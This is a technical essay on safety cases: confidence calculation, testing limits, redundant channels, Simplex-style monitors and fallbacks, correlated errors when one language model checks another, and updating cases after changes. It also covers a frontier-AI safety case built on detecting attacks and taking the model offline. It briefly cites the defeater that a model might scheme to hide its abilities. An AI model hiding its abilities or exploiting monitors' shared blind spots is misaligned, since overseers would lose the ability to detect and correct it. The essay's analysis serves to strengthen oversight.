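Assurance 2.0 assesses a whole case for logical soundness before calculating confidence in it. Software checks the argument's structure, and people then judge whether every step is deductive, whether the evidence is strong enough, and whether any defeater is still open.

A better argument can get a lower confidence figure, because the calculation ignores any premise that nobody wrote down. Suppose the braking case covers only missed braking and braking without cause, with 99% confidence in each claim. The sum-of-doubts bound gives 98%. If the engineers realise that the system can also release the brakes halfway through a stop, and add a claim about this with 90% confidence, the bound falls to 88%. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that deleting any branch of an argument raises its calculated confidence.

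However, soundness is a yes-or-no judgement, so reviewers could reasonably accept each of a hundred premises with 99% confidence even though the conclusion may be very uncertain. The next stage, probabilistic valuation, can reveal this. Assessors estimate their confidence in the assumptions and in the claims that rest directly on evidence, then combine the estimates step by step up to the top claim. Bloomfield and Rushby put little weight on the final number. They use the calculation to compare arguments, for example to see how much confidence they would lose by using a cheaper test.

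Bloomfield and Rushby originally used either the sum of doubts or a simple product, but they no longer recommend these for general use. Both give very low values for large arguments and largely ignore their structure. Their 2025 method uses different formulas for different kinds of step. When a claim divides into separate hazards, they average the confidence in each, weighted by its share of the risk. With weights of 60%, 30% and 10% and confidence of 90%, 95% and 80%, the result is 90.5%. This formula correctly gives the chance that the system copes with one dangerous situation drawn at random from the three groups. But if the claim is that the engineers have controlled every hazard, its probability cannot exceed 80%, the confidence in its weakest part.

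When two independent kinds of evidence support the same claim, the method multiplies the doubts. If testing gives 95% confidence and an analysis of the code gives 90%, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, which leaves 99.5% confidence. The method then multiplies this by the confidence in the side-claim that the two are independent. If that is 90%, the result is 89.6%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the second kind of evidence adds little, but in their formula it lowers confidence. Even if the side-claim is false, the engineers still have their test results, so a better estimate is 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%. The new method avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples but is open to others, such as this one.

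The last stage is a review of the residual doubts the team has accepted, to confirm that their risks are tolerable both individually and together. Barrett and colleagues point out that this is difficult for advanced AI. If the doubt is whether monitoring would notice a kind of cyberattack that nobody has seen before, the team has little basis for estimating either its likelihood or the harm it could do.

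### The limits of testing

Testing a system without a supporting safety argument gives only limited confidence that it will keep working. Suppose a system has run for n hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it. If every failure rate was equally plausible at the start, the probability that it runs for another m hours without failing is n/(n + m). The probability that it runs for another n hours without failing is therefore 50%.

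The braking system and the critical systems of an airliner are both limited to about one failure in a billion hours. Engineers would have to test for a billion hours, which Bloomfield and Rushby put at about 115,000 years, to support even a 50% chance of another billion hours without failure. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take more than a century.

Aircraft manufacturers manage with far less testing because they know more about their systems. Suppose careful design and verification justify 95% confidence that the software has no critical faults, in which case it will never fail critically. The remaining 5% covers software that has faults and fails at an unknown rate. Conservative Bayesian inference assumes the least favourable rate, which is low enough for the software to have a good chance of passing the test but high enough for it to fail later. If θ is the prior confidence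 in freedom from faults, the probability of another m hours without failure is at least the smallest value, over all failure rates λ, of

[θ + (1 − θ)e^(−λ(n + m))] / [θ + (1 − θ)e^(−λn)].

After n hours without failure, this gives the following results:

| Further hours without failure | No prior knowledge | θ = 50% | θ = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 50% | at least 83% | at least 98.7% |
| 10n | 9% | at least 60% | at least 96.4% |
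| 100n | 1% | at least 52% | at least 95.3% |

Bloomfield and Rushby state the result as a rule of thumb: with 95% prior confidence, n hours without failure make another 10n likely. The table's figures fit this rule, but most of the assurance comes from the prior. Before any testing, the prior guaranteed at least a 95% chance of no failure over any period, and the test raises that minimum by only 1.4 percentage points for the next 10n hours.

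Manufacturers also do not need confidence in the whole lifetime of a fleet on the first day. They can start with enough confidence to cover the first few months and the first few aircraft, then treat those flights as further evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that 10,000 hours of testing might then be adequate, provided the tests are a random sample of the conditions in which people will use the system.

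### A prior for a neural network

A prior of 95% needs strong justification, which for Bloomfield and Rushby means a near-complete understanding of how the system works.

If every missed pedestrian counts as a fault, the camera network certainly has faults, because it missed 0.15% of the pedestrians in its test. θ is then zero, and the conservative calculation gives no guarantee, however long the test. The engineers could instead count only errors that make the car brake too late. The network could be free of such faults despite the known misses, since it may detect the same pedestrian a moment later. But 95% confidence in this would be hard to justify, because there is no complete specification to verify the network against and nobody can explain its behaviour well enough to rule out a dangerous gap. The engineers also cannot use the same test results both to justify the prior and to update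 it.

They could instead claim that the network probably has a very low failure rate, without claiming that it has no faults. For the braking system, they would need good grounds before the test to believe the failure rate was near one in a billion hours, which is almost what they set out to show.

A large language model is an even worse candidate. Attackers search for inputs that make it misbehave, so a random sample of ordinary requests does not represent the inputs that matter most. At present, a prior belief that the system is nearly free of faults seems unjustifiable for any large neural network. It is more plausible for a small conventional component, such as a monitor, that engineers can specify fully and perhaps prove correct.

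### What practitioners trust

Practitioners seem to have little enthusiasm for expressing confidence as a number, according to the surveys and interviews that Bloomfield and Rushby reviewed. Some interviewees doubted that a nuanced assessment could be reduced to a number, and some doubted that the results were trustworthy. One set of interviews covered 19 practitioners, who averaged 16 years of work in assurance. All of them had used peer review to gain confidence in a case, twelve had used defeaters, and nine had used checklists. One reported that a first search for defeaters found about 25 problems that their organisation's earlier safety cases had missed. Nineteen volunteers cannot represent the whole profession, and one of them thought that colleagues relied too much on peer review.

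Only two of the 12 methods that Graydon and Holloway examined came with any empirical test. In one test, 31 master's students rated the steps of some arguments on a verbal scale. When they rated the same step twice, their answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 of a category, and the method's results differed from the students' answers by about as much. This is encouraging, but the researchers used the same answers to set the method's parameters and to test it. In the other test, 21 safety experts watched a presentation about a method, and 13 agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but this measures only their opinion of the method.

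Verbal estimates can also mislead. American officials' different interpretations of the phrase "fair chance" contributed to the failure of the Bay of Pigs invasion. Before the Challenger disaster, however, managers trusted numerical risk estimates over their engineers' worries about seals in cold weather. Bloomfield and Rushby use both cases to argue that numbers help only when they have a good basis.

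Graydon and Holloway suggest three tests for any method of calculating confidence. Different people who apply the method to the same argument should get similar results. Different acceptable arguments for the same system should also give similar results, and systems with low calculated confidence should have more accidents. The last test would be the most convincing, but it is hard to carry out because accidents are rare and most safety arguments are confidential.

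### Numbers for frontier AI cases

Barrett and colleagues tried Assurance 2.0 on part of an argument that an AI model cannot cause unacceptable harm through cyberattacks. The claim is that the developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. It rests on three subclaims: monitoring detects the attack within one day, the developer revises the safety case within five more, and the model goes offline within one more. Including side-claims, the calculation uses seven confidence levels, which they set between 60% and 90% for illustration. Adding up the doubts then guarantees no confidence in the claim, and multiplying the confidence levels gives 17%. To reach 95% by either method, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven.

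Bloomfield and Rushby later argued that the product is exact here, because each subclaim assumes that the previous stage succeeded. They calculated 22%, but they left out the side-claim that the three stages are enough, which Barrett and colleagues had put at 80%. Even a product that includes this side-claim may underestimate confidence in the claim itself. For example, if detection takes two days and revision takes three, one subclaim is false, but the model can still be offline within seven days.

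Some of the seven values depend on forecasts, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable model. Barrett and colleagues had a panel of 50 GPT-4o-mini instances, playing various experts, make such forecasts in up to five rounds and see one another's answers after each round. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters. It then estimated the chance that each of eight published defeaters to the cyber argument would hold up. Its estimates were between 62% and 73% for seven of them, including the objection that developers have a financial incentive not to shut a model down, and 19% for the eighth, that the model might scheme to hide its abilities.

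Over ten repetitions, the estimates varied by only four to seven percentage points. Barrett and colleagues count this as a strength, but copies of one model share the same training and blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. Graydon and Holloway observe that a method that always answered "medium" would also be perfectly repeatable. A newer model would probably forecast better, but its copies would still share their errors.

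Barrett and colleagues conclude that credible numbers are very difficult to get but that trying to produce them improves the safety case. They advise developers to give executives a chart that shows the calculated confidence alongside the quality of the evidence and argument and how far outside reviewers agree. In their example, the calculated confidence is low but the other ratings are better, and they expect an executive to ask why.

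## Redundant channels, monitors and fallbacks

Adding a second channel, a monitor or a fallback can make the car safer, whereas calculating confidence more carefully does not. But each addition brings new claims that the safety case has to support.

| Addition | What it requires of its parts | Claim it yields | New claims to argue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second channel, such as the lidar network | Each channel can trigger braking alone | The car misses a pedestrian only if both channels do | The channels rarely fail together, the logic that combines them works, and the extra false alarms are tolerable |
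| Monitor | It has reliable information and recognises danger early enough | The system catches the controller's dangerous decisions | The monitor checks the right condition, detects most violations and rarely raises a false alarm |
| Fallback | It can keep the car safe from any state in which it takes over | The car stays safe after the monitor rejects a decision | The switch happens in time, and whatever defeated the controller does not also defeat the fallback |

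### When two channels fail together

Let θA(x) be the chance that the camera network misses a pedestrian in situation x, and θB(x) the same for the lidar network. Their averages over all situations are the overall miss rates pA and pB. Rushby, in *Architecture, Arguments, and Confidence*, uses a model by Littlewood and Miller to calculate how often both fail:

1. Within one situation, the model treats the two misses as independent, so both networks miss with probability θA(x) × θB(x).
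2. Over all situations, the probability that both miss is the average of this product.
3. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, so P(both fail) = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB).

Suppose each network misses one pedestrian in a hundred. If the misses were independent, both networks would miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters. If the misses have a covariance of 0.0009, the probability that both networks miss is 0.0001 + 0.0009 = 0.001, ten times as high.

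This covariance arises easily. Suppose a tenth of encounters happen in heavy rain, where each network misses 10% of pedestrians, and neither misses anyone in other weather. Each then has an overall miss rate of 1%, and both miss the same person in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of encounters. A shared power supply would increase the rate of joint misses, because the networks could then fail together even within one situation.

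The covariance can also be negative. If the camera network missed people only in the dark and the lidar network only in daytime spray, they would never both miss the same person. Nuclear plants aim for this kind of difference by basing their protection channels on different physical quantities, such as temperature and pressure. Having separate teams write the software is less reliable. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe experiments in which independently developed programs did not fail independently, because some inputs are hard for everyone. They still expect diversity to improve reliability on average, but the gain for a particular system is hard to calculate.

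In the braking example, perception is allowed to violate its requirement in at most 6 × 10⁻⁵ of urgent encounters. If the two networks failed independently, each could violate it in about 0.77% of encounters, and roughly 400 encounters without a violation would be good evidence that a network meets that limit. Without independence, the engineers have to test the pair together, which takes 50,000 encounters, as many as testing a single network against the original limit.

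The logic that combines the channels can also fail. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the car kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to other to bicycle, and never determined where she was heading.

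Finally, a second channel increases false alarms if either network can trigger braking, because the car then brakes whenever either one detects a pedestrian who isn't there. Requiring both to agree would reduce these false alarms, but the car would then not brake for any pedestrian that either network missed.

### Shared errors between AI models

Developers often use one language model to check another, and the covariance matters just as much there. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how the sentences in each pair relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models the same mathematics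 problems. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open models judge whether claims were true.

| Study | Size | Result | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, first leaderboard | 71 models, 14,042 questions | When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time | 33% if they chose wrong answers at random |
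| Kim and colleagues, second leaderboard | 349 models, 12,032 questions | The same measure was 42% | 13% if they chose wrong answers at random |
| Kohli | 9 models, 1,000 sentence pairs | All nine were wrong on 51 pairs | Fewer than 1 if errors were independent |
| Chen | 67 models, 330 problems | All 67 were wrong on 17 problems | About 8, based on how often each pair failed together |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 15 models in pairs, five data sets | Both models accepted 13.3% of false claims | 9.3% if errors were independent |

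Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both fail, not how often both fail. When a checking model compares an answer with its own, a shared mistake looks like confirmation. In their data, models used as judges overrated less accurate models for this reason. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

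A large panel of models helps less than its size suggests when the models' errors are correlated. Kohli calculates that k judges are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes, where φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is about 2.2. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Even when all nine judges gave the same answer, it was wrong about 9% of the time. Some answers counted as wrong may be reasonable readings, since Kohli deliberately included sentences that people disagreed about.

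Correlations between pairs are not enough to predict how often three or more models all fail. Suppose three models each fail on 1% of questions, and each pair fails together on 0.1%. All three might fail together on 0.1% of questions, if the third model fails whenever the other two do, or they might never all fail together. Chen's 17 problems, which all 67 models got wrong, suggest that current models are closer to the first case. But 17 is a small number, and a wrong answer key could explain some of these failures.

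Choosing a checking model from a different company, a common remedy, made little difference in tests by Gorbett and colleagues. They used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another type of classifier, the rate was slightly higher for different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Accuracy mattered more than family because much of the overlap comes from p₁ × p₂, the product of the two error rates. Disagreement between two models exposed only about 40% of the more accurate one's mistakes.

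A safety case should not multiply the error rates of a model and its checker, or treat their agreement as proof. To claim that a checker catches 99% of a model's mistakes, the developer has to test the checker on mistakes that this model makes in the task they will share. A checker may do much better if it has evidence that the model lacked, for example if it can run code that the model only wrote.

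### Simplex and SOTER

A monitor and a fallback together can protect a system from a controller that nobody has verified. The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha pioneered. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical systems. It has three parts:

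- a high-performance controller, which normally runs the system but comes with no guarantee of safety;
- a safe controller, which is simpler and usually slower or more cautious;
- a switch, which monitors the system and decides which controller is in charge.

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) turned this design into a programming language for robots, with precise conditions for safety. The switch runs once every Δ seconds. If any action by the high-performance controller could take the system out of its safe set within 2Δ, the safe controller takes over. It hands back control once the system reaches a smaller, "safer" set. The switch checks two periods ahead so that the safe controller has time to act before the system leaves the safe set.

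The guarantee depends on four main conditions:

1. Both controllers run at least once every Δ seconds.
2. The safe controller can keep the system in the safe set indefinitely.
3. From any state in the safe set, the safe controller eventually brings the system into the safer set and keeps it there for at least Δ.
4. From the safer set, no controller can take the system out of the safe set within 2Δ.

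Under these conditions, the system never leaves the safe set. The third condition only ensures that the high-performance controller gets control back. The engineers need to know which commands the high-performance controller can give, but not how it chooses them.

Under the second condition, the safe set must contain only states from which the fallback can still stop the car in time. A car travelling at 50 km/h one metre from a pedestrian has not hit anyone yet, but no controller can stop it in time, so the safe set must exclude that state.

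The fallback must also take over earlier if the switch runs less often. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, the fallback has the 0.5-second delay and braking of 7 m/s² from the earlier stopping-distance example, and the controller could accelerate at up to 3 m/s². If the switch runs ten times a second, the fallback must take over when a stationary pedestrian is about 25 metres away. If it runs twice a second, the distance rises to about 44 metres, and the fallback will often brake for people who are in no danger.

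Desai and colleagues tested SOTER on a simulated drone that flew around a city for 104 hours. Safe controllers took over and prevented a possible failure 109 times, and the high-performance controllers were in control more than 96% of the time. But the drone crashed 34 times. Each time, the switch had chosen the safe controller, but the computer did not run it soon enough, which violated the first condition. Desai and colleagues expect an operating system with guaranteed timing to prevent these crashes. Their tests also assumed fixed, known obstacles, no wind and reliable estimates of the drone's position.

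SOTER also lets engineers combine protected modules. If each module meets its conditions and no two modules control the same output, the whole system keeps all their guarantees. The drone had one module for planning a route, one for following it and one for landing before the battery ran out. The theorem does not cover modules that must switch together, a case Desai and colleagues left for future work.

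### Calculating what a monitor adds

Suppose the braking controller makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours. The monitor detects 99% of these errors, and the fallback fails 1% of the times it takes over. An error leads to danger if the monitor misses it, or if the monitor detects it and the fallback fails:

0.001 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 0.0000199 per hour,

or about 2 in 100,000 hours. The additions make dangerous failures about 50 times rarer. Improving only the monitor or only the fallback could at most halve the remaining rate, because each accounts for half of it. To meet the limit of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour for missed or late braking with this controller, each would have to fail less than once in about four million times.

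The calculation relies on several assumptions about independence:

- **The monitor's blind spots are unrelated to the controller's errors.** Suppose the camera network's misses cause 20% of the errors and the monitor relies on the same network. The monitor detects none of these errors, and the rate rises to about 22 in 100,000 hours.
- **The fallback works as well during an emergency as in its tests.** A wet road may be the reason the controller failed, and it also makes stopping harder.
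- **The switch works whenever the controller fails.** Rushby describes an Airbus that lost power in two engines in 2005 because its fuel computers had stopped managing the fuel properly. The system had put the "healthier" of two computers in charge, although that one could not send commands. The backup did not start because the computers did not report that both had failed.
- **No single fault disables several parts.** A loss of electrical power could stop the controller, the monitor and the fallback at once.

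The calculation also leaves out false alarms. A monitor that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million raises a false alarm, the car brakes needlessly about once every 28 hours, or 36 times for every real error by the controller. If one in a thousand of these stops causes a rear-end collision, that adds 3.6 collisions per 100,000 hours, more than the 2 dangerous failures that remain.

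Whether false alarms are tolerable depends on what the fallback does. Rushby accepts a monitor that might wrongly warn a pilot about fuel, but not one that might needlessly restart the cockpit displays. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) makes interventions less disruptive by first reporting the violated limit to the learned controller and requesting another plan. The system switches to the safe action only if the new plan also fails the check.

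### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid the covariance when one channel is simple enough that it may have no dangerous faults. Their work began with the Sizewell B nuclear plant in England, which has two systems that can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

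Let pA be the probability that the complex channel A fails when needed, and pB the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect, meaning it has a fault that could cause a dangerous failure.

1. The system fails only if A and B both fail.
2. A perfect channel never fails, so B must be imperfect.
3. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails every time A does. The probability of system failure is therefore at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
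4. B's design is either perfect or not, and this does not change from one emergency to the next. Knowing that B is imperfect therefore gives no information about whether A will fail this time, so the probability is at most pA × pB.

By contrast, if B fails in an emergency, that emergency is probably a hard one, so A is more likely to fail too. This is why engineers can multiply a failure rate by a probability of imperfection but not by another failure rate.

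Engineers do not know pA and pB exactly, and one mistake could make both estimates too low. For example, engineers who misunderstand what the system must do could build the same error into both channels. Rushby adds a probability C for such common causes and assumes that both channels then fail. With a C of 10⁻⁵ and estimates of 10⁻³ for both pA and pB, the estimated probability that both channels fail is about 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁶, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Most of this comes from C, so proving more about channel B would hardly reduce it. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel, but the dependence between the engineers' estimates remains a problem.

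A learned monitor rarely qualifies as possibly perfect. If it has missed a pedestrian it was supposed to detect, it is certainly imperfect, so pB is 1 and the bound is pA. The monitor may still prevent many accidents, but the engineers have to show this by measuring how often it and the controller fail together.

A monitor with no learned components can still depend on machine learning for its input. Suppose a monitor checks a car's planned path against a list of objects that a neural network has detected in camera images. Engineers could prove that the check is correct, but it would still approve a path through a pedestrian who is missing from the list. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore distinguish guards that avoid machine learning from those that use it for perception.

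*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by checking a neural detector with a conventional geometric algorithm that uses lidar. The algorithm only has to detect obstacles, not identify them. Under stated conditions, it is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if y ≥ ax + b, where a and b depend on the sensor.

If a is 0.01 and b is 0.3 metres, the algorithm is certain to detect a child 0.8 metres tall from up to 50 metres away, so the car can safely travel at about 83 km/h with the braking figures above. For a person lying in the road, who is 0.4 metres high, the distance falls to 10 metres and the safe speed to about 32 km/h. A carmaker that wants this guarantee at a higher speed needs a better sensor or algorithm.

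Conventional guards also tend to be crude. The one in Perception Simplex can only stop the car. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest putting a learned safety system between the main controller and a conventional backup. The learned system could change lanes early to avoid an obstacle, so the backup would rarely have to brake hard. The safety case would rely on the backup for its strongest claims, and on the learned system only to keep emergency stops rare. But braking prevents only some accidents, so the case would still need other arguments to cover hazards such as side collisions.

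### Physical systems and general-purpose models

A monitored system needs a definition of danger that a program can check and a fallback that reduces the danger. Physical systems often have both. The braking monitor can calculate from speed and distance whether the car can still stop, and stopping is usually safer than continuing toward a pedestrian. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex for physical systems with learned components, because evidence gathered before deployment cannot cover everything these systems will encounter.

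Even for physical systems, engineers have to choose the fallback carefully. Stopping is dangerous on a railway crossing, and San Francisco has reported dozens of cases of robotaxis getting in the way of emergency crews. A cautious fallback also limits what the main controller can do. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that the main controller can operate only in states from which engineers can certify that the safe controller will recover.

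For a general-purpose model, the same approach works for harms that a program can recognise. Contracts on an agent's tool calls already do this, and blocking a call usually leaves things as they were. But no program can reliably check whether medical advice is harmful, because that depends on facts about the patient that may not appear in the conversation. Similarly, a student and a poisoner could ask for help with the same chemical reaction, and the correct answer would be the same for both.

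The fallback is also harder to specify. Refusing to answer can harm someone who urgently needs first-aid instructions, and stopping an agent halfway through moving a company's records may leave two incomplete copies. Developers can sometimes create a better fallback by designing the task so that a program can undo every step, but some steps can't be undone, such as sending an email that the recipient has already read.

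Developers therefore often use another model as the monitor, and the claim that it works depends on measurements of the errors the two models share. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a scheme for vetting the changes that AI agents propose to cloud systems, acknowledges that its judgements about the meaning of a change remain probabilistic. Runtime shields for controllers, by contrast, usually enforce formal constraints. *ADMITBench* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to industrial advice, without claiming its formal guarantees. A language model proposes an action, and an independent evaluator decides whether it is admissible.

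A developer can still give some harms stronger protection than others. The safety case could make strong claims about limits that a conventional program enforces, such as a cap on payments. If a second model checks for misleading or abusive replies, the claim about those replies would be weaker and would rest on how often both models failed on the same labelled examples.

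## Revising the case when a component changes

Suppose the carmaker's model keeps getting hit from behind when it brakes, so the carmaker fits a new controller that brakes at 5 m/s² instead of 7. The old safety case still describes the previous controller. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) explains that old evidence may reflect an outdated design or outdated assumptions about use, and that some claims may stop making sense. Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, add that new regulations and new evidence can challenge a case even if the design stays the same.

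### Finding what a change affects

Engineers can limit the work by tracing the change through the argument:

1. Mark the changed component and record exactly what is different.
2. Follow the recorded links from that component to the evidence and claims that depend on it.
3. Check whether the guarantees and assumptions in each module's interface still hold.
4. Reopen the parts that fail, and stop wherever an interface still holds.

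Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, label each part of an argument "reuse" if it still holds, "revise" if it does not, and "recheck" if the analysis cannot tell. The gentler controller would give these labels:

| Part of the case | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The camera network misses at most 0.2% of pedestrians | Reuse | The network is the same |
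| The car stops from 50 km/h within 20.7 m | Revise | It now needs 26.2 m |
| The network must report a pedestrian by 22.7 m | Revise | The distance is now 28.2 m |
| The controller decides within 0.05 s | Recheck | The timing analysis used the old program |

Their software goes through the argument twice. On the way down, it updates the claims to refer to the new design and checks whether each step is still sound. For example, a step that argues over each hazard needs revision if the new design has another hazard. The software cannot check a step written without a formal template, so it marks that step and everything below it "recheck". On the way up from the evidence, it gives each claim the worst label found beneath it, with "revise" as the worst.

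Murphy and colleagues prove that this procedure labels a claim "reuse" only if the argument still supports it, provided the templates and the checks on individual pieces of evidence are correct. They applied their tools to infusion pumps with five optional features, which combine into 20 valid products. If a change affects only one feature, the manufacturer can release the products without that feature and hold back the rest.

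The analysis also depends on someone having recorded the right links. In an example from *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (Shahin, Kokaly and Chechik, 2021), the links from a lane-departure system's visual warning lead to two claims and three pieces of evidence that a change could affect, but only in cars with that warning. An engineer who follows links from a braking controller may never reach the camera network if no one has recorded that hard braking tips the camera down.

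*Safety Case Maintenance*, a literature review, found that most methods err in the other direction by marking too many parts as affected, and that companies still do this work by hand. fortiss' *Assurance Case Maintenance* therefore separates the potential effects of a change from its actual effects. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) gives a simple way to do this for an automated parking system. After a change to the requirements, software re-runs the checks for the four goals that the change affects directly, and for five others only if the first results change.

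### Replacing the controller without retesting perception

The old evidence about perception established that perception(S) ⊆ wp(controller)(S), where wp(controller)(S) is the set of perception outputs from which the old controller keeps the car in the safety envelope S. The new controller needs perception(S) ⊆ wp(controller′)(S). This follows from the old evidence if

wp(controller)(S) ⊆ wp(controller′)(S),

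because everything in perception(S) is then in the first set and therefore also in the second. The new controller must be able to handle everything the old one could. Rueß and Burton print the inclusion the other way round, which would approve a controller that never brakes, because it is safe in fewer situations than the old one.

The gentler controller fails the condition. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h when the network correctly detects a pedestrian 22 metres ahead. The old controller stops the car after 20.7 metres, but with the gentler one, the car hits the pedestrian at about 23 km/h.

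The new car may still be safe if it fails the condition, because the old controller may have been able to handle reports that the network never produces. The engineers can instead check whether the existing evidence meets the new requirement. If their tests show that the network locates pedestrians from 50 metres away, that covers the 28.2 metres it now needs at 50 km/h. At 80 km/h on a dry road, however, the required distance rises from 48.4 to 62.5 metres, so the engineers would need a better network or a speed limit of about 70 km/h.

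A controller that brakes harder can also fail. If S forbids collisions from behind, braking at 9 m/s² may be unsafe where braking at 7 m/s² was safe.

The condition assumes that perception always meets its requirement, but a real network meets it only most of the time. A controller that brakes harder tilts the camera further, which may make the network fail more often. A controller that uses more of a shared processor may slow the network down. The engineers can reuse the measured failure rate only if the network runs as it did before, and in much the same situations, with the new controller.

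### Retraining a network

When engineers edit one routine in a conventional program, they can often show that the others behave as before. Retraining a neural network adjusts weights that it uses for many different images, so training on more images of rainy nights can change how the network responds to a construction worker at noon.

Suppose rainy nights make up 20% of encounters in a city, and retraining a pedestrian-detection network cuts its miss rate on those nights from 5% to 0.3%. In all other conditions, the miss rate was 0.1% for everyone. After retraining, it rises to 3% for construction workers, who are 1% of pedestrians, and stays at 0.1% for everyone else. The overall miss rate falls from about 1.1% to 0.16%. But the safety case also claims that the network misses at most 1% of any one group, and after retraining this is false for construction workers.

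Every test result about the old network therefore needs rechecking, including those that have nothing to do with rain. The continuous-evolution pattern requires a comparison with the previous version, and that comparison has to cover each group separately. The engineers can still reuse the hazard log, the distance requirement and the audit of the image labels.

Module interfaces can reduce the work of revising a safety case. *Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases* (Jaradat, 2018) proposes contracts for this purpose, because seemingly minor changes can have major effects on a safety case. For example, if a camera module's network is retrained and still meets every guarantee in the module's contract, the braking module can stay as it is.

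Claims about the camera and lidar together are an exception. Retraining could make the two networks miss the same people more often without changing the camera network's own miss rate, so the engineers have to test the pair again.

### When a supplier changes a model without notice

Engineers can mark a component as changed only if they know that it has changed. A carmaker can prevent unnoticed changes by storing a digital fingerprint of the approved network file in the car and blocking any file that does not match. A customer who uses a language model over the internet has no file to check. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* lists model updates among the events that may invalidate assumptions made during development.

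Suppose a hospital's tests showed that a model omits an allergy from 0.2% of its summaries of patient records. To detect changes, the hospital has the model summarise 1,000 new test records with known allergies each day, and investigates if it finds seven or more omissions. The old model averages two omissions a day and triggers a false alarm about once every 220 days. If an update raises the rate to 1%, the hospital has an 87% chance of noticing on the first day. If the rate only doubles to 0.4%, the daily chance is 11%, and the hospital will take nine days on average to notice. The test also does not detect other errors, such as invented diagnoses.

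The hospital could negotiate a contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of updates, but its safety case would then assume that the supplier complies. A safer design would display the allergy list from the hospital's own database beside every summary. The claim that doctors can see each recorded allergy would then hold even if the supplier changed the model.

### Dynamic safety cases

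*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) left open when and how developers should update a safety case after deployment. One approach is a dynamic safety case, which links measurements from the running system to claims in the argument. In *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Diemert (2026) credits the term to Denney and colleagues. In Diemert's definition, engineers reassess their confidence after every change to the case and use the result to decide whether to keep operating the system.

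The measurements are called safety performance indicators. Under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, each indicator has a threshold, and crossing it means the associated claim is violated. Lagging indicators count past harm or failures, such as accidents. Leading indicators, such as a rise in low-confidence detections, can give earlier warning.

*Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime* (Jaradat and Punnekkat) applies this idea to automated factory vehicles, and *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a robot that inspects a nuclear storage facility. The table compares these proposals with two others.

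| Proposal | Measurements | What triggers a review | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herd and Heinemann, traffic cone detector | Frames in which the network misses at least half the cones | Disbelief in the claim exceeds a limit, ideally for some time | Fleet operators and safety managers |
| Jaradat and Punnekkat, factory vehicles | Failure rates of the most critical parts | A rate exceeds the maximum in the part's contract | Engineers, who revisit the fault tree and the argument |
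| Abeywickrama and colleagues, inspection robot | Violated assumptions, and confidence in each claim | A violation, or confidence below a limit such as 0.95 | Software repeats cheap analyses, and people review high-stakes claims |
| Diemert, hospital ventilator | Rates of excess pressure, memory errors and voltage faults | Belief in the top claim falls below "high" | The ventilator's developers |

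Some of these measurements are hard to obtain in practice. Herd and Heinemann use simulator data to identify the cones the network missed. A real car would need a substitute, such as disagreement between camera and lidar, which fails when both miss the same cone. Abeywickrama and colleagues have so far implemented only the design stage of their framework, so its review triggers remain a proposal.

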